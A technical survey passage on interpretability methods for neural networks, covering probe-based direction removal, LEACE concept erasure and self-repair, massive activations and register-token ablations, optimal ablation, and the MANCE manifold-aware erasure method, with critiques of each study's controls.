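*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) studied a version of ViT-B/16 trained only to classify images. The model divides each image into 196 square patches and has 12 blocks, with activations of 768 numbers. The test images show indoor scenes for which the distance to every point is known. Sanghavi averaged the distance over each patch, divided it by 10 metres, and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict this scaled distance from the patch's activation. The average error was lowest at layer 8, where it was 0.0875, or about 0.88 metres. In a network with random weights, the error of a probe at the same layer was 1.12 metres.

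A linear probe predicts wᵀh + b, where h is the activation, w is a weight vector and b is a constant. Sanghavi scaled w to length 1, used it as the depth direction, and removed it by orthogonal projection. As a control, Sanghavi also removed random directions, one at a time. The last column gives the average and standard deviation over ten of them.

| Layer | Unedited error | Depth direction removed | Increase | Random direction removed |
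|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1127 | 0.2850 | 153% | 0.1228 ± 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.0875 | 0.2291 | 162% | 0.0874 ± 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.0878 | 0.1305 | 49% | 0.0892 ± 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.0875 | 0.1601 | 83% | 0.0874 ± 0.001 |
| 12 | 0.0992 | 0.2331 | 135% | 0.0992 ± 0.000 |

The increase was between 49% and 165% across all 13 sets of activations. The abstract reports an effect below 1% for random directions, but it was 9% at layer 0 and 1.6% at layer 6.

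Part of the large increases in error comes from the probes' constant terms rather than from the loss of depth information. After the projection, wᵀh is zero for every patch, so a frozen probe predicts its constant term, b, for all of them. The probe appears to have been frozen, since a refitted one could have learned the average depth. The error after removal is therefore the error of a constant guess, and it differs between layers because some probes' constants are closer to the typical depth than others. At layer 6, the constant guess has an error of 0.1305. Using that guess at every layer in the table would raise the error by at most about 49%, so losing all depth information need not raise it further. A refitted probe, or a removal that preserved the mean, would avoid the rest of the increase.

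Sanghavi instead takes the small increase at layer 6 as a sign that depth is spread over several directions there. Sanghavi acknowledges that it is circular to remove the direction a probe reads and then test that probe, but argues that the random control makes the result non-trivial. The control doesn't help much, because a random direction in a 768-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to w, so removing it barely affects a frozen probe, whatever w encodes.

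A dose-response test at layer 8 has the same weakness. Sanghavi removed between 0% and 100% of the component, in steps of 10%, and the error rose smoothly. Sanghavi argues that it would have risen erratically if the direction were unrelated to how the network encodes depth. But removing a fraction α of the component makes the prediction (1 − α)wᵀh + b, which changes at a constant rate with α for every patch. The average error is therefore a convex function of α, and because training had already brought it close to its minimum at α = 0, it was almost certain to rise smoothly. Any well-trained linear probe would produce a similar curve.

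Refitting the probe after the removal would test whether the activations encode depth along only one direction. In Jiang's small networks, a refitted probe usually did as well as the original had before the removal. Sanghavi's removal results are all probe errors at the edited layer, so they don't show how later layers respond or, as the paper says, whether the network uses depth to classify images.

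### Replacing only the depth component

A second experiment does measure the effect on later layers. Sanghavi chose 20 pairs of images with very different depths. At some layer L, Sanghavi replaced the component of one image's activations along that layer's depth direction with the other image's component and left the rest unchanged. The remaining blocks ran as usual, and a frozen probe at each later layer measured how far the predicted depth had moved towards that of the other image. A complete move counts as 1, which is the value at layer L by construction.

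| Layer of the swap | One layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.535 | 0.323 | 0.166 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.764 | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| 11 | 0.483 | – | – | 0.483 |

After a swap at layer 1, only 5% of the effect is left two layers later. A swap at layer 8 lasts longest, with 76% left after one layer, 40% after two and 18% at the end of the network. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer instead of just carrying it forward.

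That is plausible, but the effect could also seem to fade because each layer has its own probe. If the later blocks did not respond to the swap at all, the residual connections would carry the change forward at full size, still pointing along layer L's depth direction. A later probe would detect it only to the extent that its own weights point the same way. If the cosine between the two directions were 0.5, and everything else were equal, the measured effect would be 0.5 even though the change had not shrunk. A probe's weights can also differ from the direction in which the property moves activations, as in the plaster example from skin photographs. Measuring the component along the original direction at each later layer would show how much of the change the network had overwritten.

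Language models overwrite some of what earlier layers add, even without intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous one's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When the strength of one layer's contribution was changed, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. The paper also notes that earlier work on vision transformers found positive similarities between layers, so this mechanism may not explain why the depth signal fades.

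### Erasing galaxy size from AION-1

*AION-1* (2025) introduced a family of astronomy encoders trained on five large sky surveys to fill in missing parts of observations. Zhang and colleagues studied a version with about 300 million parameters, 12 blocks and 12 attention heads per block. Its input is nine tokens for measurements of a galaxy's brightness and of dust in the Milky Way, and 576 tokens for an image of the galaxy.

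They kept the encoder fixed and trained a small network on its output to predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light by the expansion of the universe, which indicates how far away the galaxy is. They measured R², the share of the variation in redshift that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. R² was 0.869 without the image and 0.931 with it.

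Spatial extent, the measure of a galaxy's apparent size, is based on how much of its light falls outside a small circle at its centre. One test of whether the prediction depends on size replaced each image with a compact blob of the same brightness, which reduced R² to 0.556, well below the score without any image. A heavy blur, which makes galaxies look larger, reduced it to 0.766. The blob worsened predictions most for the largest galaxies, with an R² of 0.309 for the largest fifth and 0.671 for the smallest. The blur worsened them most for the smallest galaxies, with an R² of 0.540 for the smallest fifth and 0.793 for the largest.

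Zhang and colleagues argue that if the images had merely been off-distribution, predictions would have suffered equally for galaxies of every size. This is good evidence that the model uses size, but it doesn't quite rule out the off-distribution explanation, because a compact image may be a more unusual combination with a large galaxy's brightness measurements than with a small galaxy's.

They then erased size inside the encoder:

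1. They ran the unedited encoder on 54,204 galaxies and averaged the output of block 1 over all tokens, which gave one vector per galaxy.
2. They fitted LEACE to these averages, with size as the label. Since size is a single number, the edit removes one direction.
3. They applied the edit to every token at the output of block 1 and ran the other 11 blocks as usual.
4. At each later stage, they averaged the activations over tokens again, trained new linear probes for size and redshift, and tested them on 13,551 other galaxies.

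For a control, they fitted the same kind of edit to randomly shuffled size labels. The table gives the R² of the refitted probes.

| Stage | Size, unedited | Size, erased | Size, control | Redshift, unedited | Redshift, erased | Redshift, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 output | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| Block 2, after attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.912 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
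| Block 2 output | 0.915 | 0.910 | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| Block 4 output | 0.928 | 0.916 | 0.927 | 0.866 | 0.837 | 0.857 |
| Block 8 output | 0.936 | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.901 | 0.857 | 0.894 |
| End of encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.932 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

At the edited layer, the probe could no longer predict galaxy size. One attention step later, it did almost as well as in the unedited network. The difference was 0.003 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.005), which meets the standard for recovery set out earlier. BERT and Wav2Vec2 also restored erased properties, but here a probe placed between attention and the MLP shows that the attention step was enough to restore size.

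### How one attention step could restore the size

The residual connection carries the edited activations past the attention step unchanged, and their average over tokens has no covariance with galaxy size. The size signal that the next probe detects must therefore come from what the attention step added.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the edit to token averages, which leaves information in the individual tokens that attention can use. Editing every token and then averaging gives the same vector as editing the average, so a linear probe on the averages is certain to fail, at least on the fitting data, but a linear probe on individual tokens may still succeed. The speech studies had the same problem with averages and single frames. Attention is well suited to using the remaining information because it takes weighted averages of the tokens.

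Suppose a galaxy has four image tokens, and one coordinate of the edited activations is (4, 0, 0, 0) for a compact galaxy and (1, 1, 1, 1) for an extended one. Both average 1, so a probe on the averages can't tell them apart. If an attention head uses the coordinate itself as the score for each token, the compact galaxy's first token gets 95% of the weight and the output is 3.79. For the extended galaxy, all weights are equal and the output is 1, so a linear probe can now separate the two. AION-1 also normalises each token separately before attention, so values that cancelled in the plain average may no longer cancel.

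Evidence from block 1 suggests that the tokens carry this kind of information. In the head whose output best predicts size, tokens inside the galaxy attend most to its brightest parts, much as in the example. A single direction accounts for 84% of the variance in this head's image-token outputs within a galaxy. A token's position along that direction tracks its distance from the centre of the image, with an average absolute correlation of 0.74. Averaging over tokens discards most of that pattern. These measurements come from the unedited network, before the point where the eraser acts.

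Information about galaxy size is also spread over all 12 heads of block 1. A probe on the best single head predicts size with an R² of 0.767, and probes on each of the other heads reach between 0.448 and 0.643. A probe on all 12 heads reaches 0.891. Leaving out the best head lowers this to 0.771, while leaving out any other head lowers it by at most 0.006.

This explains why setting the best head's output to zero lowered the R² for redshift by less than 0.001. Since a zero output might be off-distribution, Zhang and colleagues also replaced it with the same head's output for a galaxy at nearly the same redshift but from the opposite end of the size range. The predicted redshift moved by less than 1% of the difference between the two galaxies' predictions.

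However, redundancy across heads can't fully explain the recovery after LEACE. The eraser acts on the block's combined output, so it removes the linear trace that all the heads leave in the average. Redundancy does make it more likely that traces of galaxy size survive in some other form.

Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish whether the encoder recomputes the erased representation or forms a different one. One could test the token-based explanation by fitting the eraser to individual tokens instead of averages, or by training a probe with its own attention weights on the edited output of block 1. If that probe could predict size, the information would still have been present in that output after the edit, and the next attention step would only have moved it back into the average.

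### What the erasure still cost

Although size became readable again, R² for redshift at the end of the encoder was still 0.054 lower than without the edit (95% interval 0.050 to 0.058). The control lowered it by 0.011 (0.009 to 0.012). The restored information about size evidently did not fully replace what the edit had removed.

The loss was 0.105 at the edited layer, fell to 0.006 right after the attention step in block 2, and then grew to 0.054 by the end of the encoder. Zhang and colleagues describe the overall drop from 0.105 to 0.054 as a partial recovery. Between the attention step in block 2 and the end of the encoder, R² for redshift rose by 0.095 in the unedited network, 0.085 with the control edit and 0.048 after the erasure. The network therefore made up for nearly all of the immediate loss, but its later blocks then added only about half as much readable information about redshift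 as usual.

Later blocks may depend on size in its original form, for example along the erased direction or at particular tokens, and the restored version may not supply it there. Alternatively, the edit may have pushed activations outside their normal distribution. The eraser was fitted to averages over hundreds of tokens, which normally vary much less than single tokens do. The edit could therefore move some tokens much further than it moves any average, with the large shifts cancelling out in the galaxy's average.

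The drop in R² cannot distinguish between these explanations. Abnormal activations in later layers cannot explain all of the loss, since redshift was already harder to read at the edited layer. Testing the second explanation would require Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distances for individual tokens.

The control is also weaker than it looks, because it probably changes the activations less than the galaxy-size eraser does. The LEACE formula implies that an eraser fitted to shuffled labels changes the averaged activations by an average of about 1/768 of their total variance, no more than removing a random direction would. The galaxy-size eraser's larger edit may therefore explain some of the gap between 0.054 and 0.011. These figures also come from refitted probes. The trained redshift predictor can't adapt to the edit, so it could lose more.

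### Self-repair in language models

Researchers had already found that language models can compensate for deleted components, an effect they call self-repair. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model, replacing the output of one layer at a time with outputs from other prompts. They tested 1,209 prompts about facts and tracked the score that the model gives its most likely next token. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to that score. Its total effect also includes every change that its removal causes in later layers.

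The total effect was often smaller than the direct effect. Later attention layers compensated, as mentioned earlier, and some late MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network during training, although earlier researchers had suspected that models learn such robustness from it.

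Rushing and Nanda found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, then later components have repaired the other 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

Besides the change in normalisation described earlier, a few neurons accounted for much of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in more than 40% of cases. Such neurons often opposed the head's effect in the unedited model and did so less after the head was removed. This agrees with Ahmad and colleagues' account, in which some components push against a signal all the time. Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict from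 the model's weights alone which components would respond most strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the 81 directions they tested.

The recovery in AION-1 differs from self-repair in language models in two ways. The language-model studies removed a component's output, so the information that component had read stayed in the residual stream, where later components could use it, whereas LEACE edits the stream itself. The language-model studies also measured the score of a predicted token, while Zhang and colleagues measured whether a probe could read a property. McGrath and colleagues had listed as an open question whether features return as scores do, and the AION-1 result is an example of a feature returning.

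Self-repair also means that later components contribute differently after the removal, which no one has shown for AION-1. Block 2's attention may extract size from the individual tokens whether or not they are edited, in which case nothing needs to compensate. Comparing the attention's output with and without the edit would show whether it changed.

Rushing and Nanda warn that other apparent self-repair may, like the part due to normalisation, be a side effect of pushing a model off-distribution. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives evidence that disturbance alone doesn't explain all of it, because which heads were removed mattered more than how strongly the model was disturbed. The paper looked for backup heads, which take over when the three heads that normally do a task are removed. For comparison, it removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage and changed the output by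 a similar amount. Removing the real set identified the backups with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, while the matched sets scored 0.40.

In image classifiers too, testing one part at a time can understate how much the network relies on several parts together. Kousar and Zia replaced either all the Mamba layers or all the attention layers of MambaVision with their average outputs. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from replacing each layer alone. Changes of the same size but with shuffled coordinates compounded much less.

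The same can be true of directions. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested Ouro, a language model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. Removing one concept's direction during the second pass left all 42 answers unchanged, but removing ten directions left only 6 unchanged. The paper concludes that the next pass can reconstruct what a narrow edit deletes. However, the ten directions were those that best reproduced the whole activation, so removing them also deleted much more of it, which could explain some of the changed answers.

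## Replacing with zero or with the average: very large activations and register tokens

Removing a direction always leaves some value in its place, and that value can disrupt later layers more than the loss of information does. In the earlier example, a coordinate has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Setting it to 0 or to 10 for every input deletes the same information, but only 0 is an unusual value for later layers to receive.

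Suppose a later unit outputs max(0, x − 8), where x is this coordinate. On ordinary inputs the unit outputs about 2, and it outputs zero only about 2% of the time. With x fixed at 10, it outputs 2 for every input, so later layers lose the variation but keep the usual level. With x fixed at 0, it outputs zero for every input. If the network's answers get much worse only in the second case, the network depends on the coordinate's usual level and not on its variation across inputs. A refitted linear probe at the edited layer can't show this difference, because it would score the same after both edits.

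### Outlier dimensions in BERT

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found an early sign that a few coordinates matter far more than the rest. They looked in the LayerNorm that ends each BERT layer for coordinates whose learned scale and shift were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, two of the 768 coordinates qualified.

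They then set the scale and shift of those two coordinates to zero in all 12 layers, which makes the coordinates zero in every layer's output. This amounts to orthogonally removing two directions, each along a coordinate axis, at every layer. BERT's loss on filling in hidden words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, compared with 2.31 after removing two random coordinates. In RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85, and the network predicted "dinner" where the text had "action".

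The damage also depended on whether the network could adapt. Scores fell by 8.6 to 44.1 points when Kovaleva and colleagues removed the two coordinates from copies of BERT-base already trained for particular language tasks, but by only 0.7 to 2.9 points when they removed them before that training. BERT evidently doesn't need these coordinates to do the tasks, although the training may have taught it to find the same information elsewhere. All of this evidence comes from task error, and because the method always sets the coordinates to zero, it cannot separate the loss of information from the effect of an unusual value.

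### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) later made that separation in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. What they call a massive activation is a single number, one coordinate of one token's activation, with a magnitude above 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median magnitude in that layer. The researchers found at most four among about 40,000 numbers in the language model LLaMA2-7B. These always occupy the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32.

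The researchers set these numbers to zero or to their averages only at the layer where they first appear, then ran the remaining layers. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. They also edited the two largest values in CLIP ViT-L, an image encoder.

| Model and measure | Unedited | Set to zero | Set to average |
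|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, perplexity | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-7B, accuracy on five tasks (%) | 68.95 | 36.75 | 68.94 |
| LLaMA2-13B, perplexity | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B, accuracy on five tasks (%) | 71.94 | 37.50 | 71.92 |
| CLIP ViT-L, ImageNet accuracy (%) | 75.5 | 59.8 | 75.5 |

Replacing the very large activations with zero or with their average removes any information they carry about the input, so the difference between the two edits' effects comes entirely from the value left behind. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, so zero is 18 standard deviations from the average. In LLaMA2-13B, it is 88 standard deviations away. A coordinate of median size in LLaMA2-7B averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so zero is an ordinary value for it, and zeroing an equal number of such coordinates did no harm.

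Normalisation probably explains much of the damage. LLaMA2-7B uses RMSNorm, which divides each activation of 4,096 numbers by its root mean square. Suppose the first token has values of 2,557 and −1,507 in the two special coordinates, and the other coordinates have a root mean square of 0.5. RMSNorm then divides the activation by about 46. If the two special coordinates are set to zero, it divides by about 0.5 instead, so every other coordinate reaches the next attention step about 93 times larger than usual. Replacing the two values with their averages leaves the divisor almost unchanged.

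Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. They tested each model with and without the special marker token that usually comes first in the input, which the main experiments of 2024 had left out. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text with the token included. Setting the massive activations to their averages left perplexity unchanged to two decimal places in all of these models.

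| Model | Unedited, or set to average | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |

Zeroing therefore ranges from almost harmless to catastrophic. The damage tended to be worse in models where the large values appear suddenly, stay constant and vanish suddenly, but Owen and colleagues found exceptions and no reliable way to predict the damage. Whether an extreme value does harm depends on what the later layers do with it, as with the other divergences discussed earlier.

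It also matters which tokens the average is taken over. Owen and colleagues computed separate averages for the first token and for later tokens, because the values differ so much in scale. The usual mean-preserving projection uses a single average for all tokens. Suppose a coordinate is 2,500 at the first token and near 0 at the other 999. Its overall average is about 2.5, so replacing the first token's value with that average is hardly different from setting it to zero.

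This may explain an earlier result that seems to contradict the table: setting the top principal component of Llama-3.1-8B's activations to its mean sharply raised the prediction loss. Excluding the affected tokens from the edit would avoid the problem. Using separate averages for first and later tokens would also avoid it, but would leave a fixed difference between the two groups, which a probe could use if the erased property were correlated with position.

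### Why networks develop such values

According to Sun, Chen and colleagues, massive activations work as biases, constants that a network adds whatever the input. After normalisation, a token with massive activations is close to zero everywhere except in the coordinates that hold them, so it looks nearly the same in every text. Later tokens give much of their attention to this token, which is called an attention sink, and what they receive from it is nearly constant. When the researchers gave each attention head of a small GPT-2 model an extra key and value to learn as explicit biases, the model trained just as well and developed no massive activations.

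Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through the layers. One or two early blocks, usually MLPs, write them into the residual stream. The residual connections carry them forward, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. The first token triggers this reliably because it can attend only to itself in these left-to-right models, and so goes through the same linear map in every text. In the seven models tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

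They also trained language models with 7 billion parameters from scratch to see whether massive activations are necessary. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and perplexity was 10.1. An extra normalisation at the end of each block reduced the largest activation to 520 and perplexity to 9.8, while attention sinks remained about as common. Giving each attention head a gate that depends on the current activation also removed most of the sinks, without raising perplexity. Such a network can therefore do without massive activations if it is trained without them, even though deleting them after training can destroy it. BERT's outlier dimensions showed the same pattern.

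It is still unclear what causes massive activations, what they do, and how they relate to attention sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear one or two layers before sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia, and together with them in Llama. The order in GPT-2 and Pythia fits the view that massive activations cause the sinks, but the retrained models show that sinks can also form without them. McClendon and colleagues attribute the large values more to the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights in training, than to the architecture. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that massive activations and sinks together keep attention from mixing tokens too much. Owen and colleagues found that explicit biases don't eliminate massive activations in every model.

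### Register tokens in DINO vision transformers

Some vision transformers have extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. Without them, large models tend to store information about the whole image in some of the patch tokens, which makes those tokens less useful for tasks such as outlining objects. The 2024 study of massive activations found that registers also behave like biases. Replacing all register activations in every layer with their averages changed ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in four sizes of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels.

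Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, compared this replacement with zeroing. They used DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with four registers, and its successor DINOv3, which also has four. Each came in a small version with activations of 384 numbers and a larger one with 768, and all had 12 blocks. After every block, they replaced the registers in one of four ways:

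- Zero: a vector of zeros.
- Average: the register's average at that layer over 5,000 images.
- Noise: random numbers with the same mean and variance as the register's coordinates.
- Shuffle: the register's activation from another image in the batch, chosen afresh at each layer.

These edits replace whole tokens rather than directions, so they delete everything a register holds. The four tasks were classifying images, retrieving another view of the same image, matching patches between two views (correspondence), and labelling each patch with the object it shows (segmentation). The table gives the small models' percentage scores on the three tasks for which the paper reports all four replacements.

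| Registers | DINOv2, classification | DINOv2, correspondence | DINOv2, segmentation | DINOv3, classification | DINOv3, correspondence | DINOv3, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 67.3 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.9 | 78.5 |
| Zero | 48.4 | 64.3 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 57.8 | 47.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
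| Shuffle | 67.8 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 |

Replacements other than zeroing also remove or scramble the registers' information about the image, but they changed no score by more than 0.6 points. Zeroing alone would therefore overstate how much the encoder needs this information. The larger models gave similar results, with DINOv3's classification accuracy going from 73.3% to 36.8% with zeroing and to 73.4% with the average. In the small DINOv2, retrieval fell by only 0.6 points even with zeroing.

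Shuffling register activations between images is a good example of harmless divergence. Each activation is natural on its own, but ordinary inputs never produce a register whose activation comes from one image at layer 5 and a different image at layer 6.

A zeroed token still takes part in the computation. LayerNorm turns a vector of zeros into its learned shift, so all four registers have the same key and value in the next attention step. That key and value are unlike those produced in training, and the other tokens' attention weights on the registers must still be above zero.

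Parodi and colleagues measured the effect on attention with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of weights that each sum to one. Let P be a token's attention weights in the unedited run, Q its weights in the edited run, and M the average of the two. Then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the tokens that receive attention. The result is 0 if the weights are identical and, with natural logarithms, at most 0.69. For example, if a token changes its weights on two others from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8), the divergence is 0.19.

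The first block's attention is the same in both runs, because the edit comes after it. The divergence then grows with depth under zeroing and stays close to zero with the average. These are the values at the last layer, averaged over attention heads and 1,000 images:

| Encoder | Registers set to zero | Registers set to average |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 0.144 | 0.005 |
| DINOv3, small | 0.177 | 0.001 |
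| DINOv2, larger | 0.232 | 0.009 |
| DINOv3, larger | 0.183 | 0.002 |

Unlike a task score, this directly measures what happens inside later layers. Because it compares each image with its own unedited run, it shows how much attention changed but doesn't show whether the new pattern is off-distribution.

Parodi and colleagues interpret the growth as a disturbance that cascades through the network. Propagation is likely part of the cause, but they zero the registers again after every block, so it can't be the only one. In the unmodified network, the registers also receive more attention in later layers, so zeroing them there can disrupt more. Zeroing the registers at only one early layer would separate these effects.

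Zeroing also changed the last layer's patch activations far more than replacing with the average did. After zeroing, their cosine similarity to the unedited activations was 0.61 in the small DINOv2 and 0.58 in the small DINOv3. With the average, it was 0.96 and 0.999. The paper cites these figures as proof that the replacements change the network's internal state. That is fair for DINOv2, but a cosine similarity of 0.999 is a change of less than three degrees, so DINOv3's unchanged performance with the average is unsurprising.

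Zeroing four random patch tokens lowered the small models' classification accuracy by at most one point, so a few zero vectors are not harmful at every position. But this control is weaker than it looks, because registers can receive far more attention than patches. In the last layer of the small DINOv3, the class token, which summarises the image, gives 29% of its attention to the four registers, while four average patches out of 196 can receive at most about 1.5%.

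Another of the paper's conclusions still rests on zeroing. Setting the class token to zero lowered segmentation by 37.1 points in the small DINOv2 without registers but by only 0.7 points in the version with them. Parodi and colleagues infer that registers make the patches less dependent on the class token. Without registers, however, the class token may supply a constant that the patches depend on, and zeroing would then exaggerate the dependence in the same way. Their test of replacing the class token with its average does not rule this out, because they measured only classification. The classifier's input is that token, so fixing it at any constant reduces accuracy to chance.

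### When the average is not natural either

Replacing massive activations with their average works well because they vary so little. In other cases, no input may produce the average. For example, if a coordinate is −5 for half the inputs and 5 for the rest, its average is 0, which never occurs. Setting a coordinate to a fixed value also removes all its variance, so the edited activations as a set are unlike any natural sample. This made little difference for the DINO registers, since noise and shuffling, which keep the variance, gave almost the same scores as the average.

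Replacing with zero is sometimes better than replacing with the average. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for 90% of inputs and 10 for the others, and a later unit responds whenever it exceeds 0.5. The average is 1, so setting the coordinate to its average makes the unit respond to every input, which is wrong for 90% of them. Setting it to zero means the unit never responds, which is wrong for only 10%.

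Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose choosing the constant by its effect on the output. They distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information that the network was using. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts later layers into a state that never arose in training. To measure how much a component matters, one wants the harm from deletion with as little spoofing as possible. Optimal ablation therefore replaces the component with

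a* = the constant a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

where M(x) is the unedited network's output for input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L is the loss between the two, and E is the average over inputs.

No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. A replacement drawn at random, independently of the input, has an expected loss equal to an average of the losses for the individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. This applies to zero, the mean and a value from a random other input. Any extra damage they do must come from spoofing, since the best constant carries no more information about the input than they do.

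To find a*, Li and Janson started from the mean and adjusted it by gradient descent. They tested attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, the loss with a* was 11.1% of the loss with zero, 33.0% of the loss with the mean and 17.7% of the loss with a value from another input. By this measure, the replacement value accounted for most of a typical component's apparent importance, even when that value was the mean.

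The same idea would be easy to apply to a removed direction u, with the edit h′ = h − u(uᵀh − a), where a is the only number to find for each direction. Adding the same constant to every activation doesn't help a linear classifier, so no choice of a can undo an erasure at the edited layer.

However, a low loss does not show that the later activations are natural. The search is based only on the network's output, so it may settle on a value that no input produces if that value triggers something useful in later layers. Performance can even improve when a network leaves its usual state. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that moderately weakening attention sinks improved language models' results, but removing the sinks completely made the results worse. Li and Janson also acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, because every constant may convey something about the input to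 the network.

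## Confining the edit to the neighbourhood of natural activations

Whatever replacement value is used, removing a direction moves every activation along that same direction, whether or not natural activations vary that way. In July 2026 Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar proposed MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure), which chooses a separate path for each activation. They assume that natural activations lie close to a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. They hypothesize that an edit confined to this surface damages other concepts less than an unconfined edit that removes the target concept equally well.

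### How MANCE moves an activation

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a small nonlinear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. For each activation x, find its nearest neighbours among the natural activations. Their principal components give the directions in which natural activations vary locally.
3. Compute the classifier's gradient at x, the direction in which its output changes fastest. Keep only the part along the local directions, weight each of these by the neighbours' spread along it, and scale the result to length 1. Call it û.
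4. Replace x with x − λ(ûᵀx)û, choosing λ so that the step is at most a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 60 rounds, retraining the classifier every eight rounds.

Suppose x is (2, 1, 0), and its neighbours have a spread of 1.2 along the first coordinate, 0.3 along the second and 0.01 along the third. MANCE keeps the first two as local directions. If the classifier's gradient is (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), dropping the third coordinate and weighting the other two by their spreads gives (0.576, 0.192, 0), or (0.95, 0.32, 0) after scaling to length 1. The neighbours are about 1 away on average, so the step has length 0.1 and ends at (1.91, 0.97, 0). A step of the same length along the gradient ends at (1.95, 0.94, −0.06), which moves the third coordinate by six times its usual spread. The confined step changes the classifier's output only about two thirds as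 much, so it is slower.

With λ = 1, the formula would be orthogonal removal of û. In the language models λ averaged 29, so a typical step pushes the component along û far past zero. Reversing û leaves the step unchanged, so the step doesn't always lower the classifier's output, and MANCE may work partly by mixing the classes rather than by moving them steadily together.

The cap limits each step but not the total distance, and steps tangent to a curved surface gradually leave it. On a ring of radius 1 whose points have neighbours 0.2 away, 60 tangent steps of 0.02 end about 1% outside the ring. With neighbours 1 away, the steps are 0.1 long, and 60 of them end about 26% outside. MANCE also recalculates the distance to the neighbours from the edited position, so the cap allows longer steps as an activation drifts away.

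### Removing simpler signals first

Two variants apply closed-form edits before the loop starts. MANCE+ applies LEACE, and MANCE++ applies LEACE and then removes the two directions along which the classes' covariance matrices differ most. In the earlier toy example, where a coordinate is 0 for one class and −1 or +1 for the other, the coordinate's variance is 0 in the first class and 1 in the second, so the covariance correction removes it. This correction is an ordinary orthogonal projection that sets the removed components to zero, without any constraint that keeps the edited activations near natural ones.

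Avitan and colleagues tested 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and edited activations from the middle layer of each. They erased three concepts: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the gender of a biography's subject, and whether a response is safe. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of a nonlinear probe refitted after each stage. The last column uses the round that erased the most while lowering accuracy on a control concept by at most five points.

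| Concept | Majority guess | LEACE | LEACE and covariance correction | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 53.9 |
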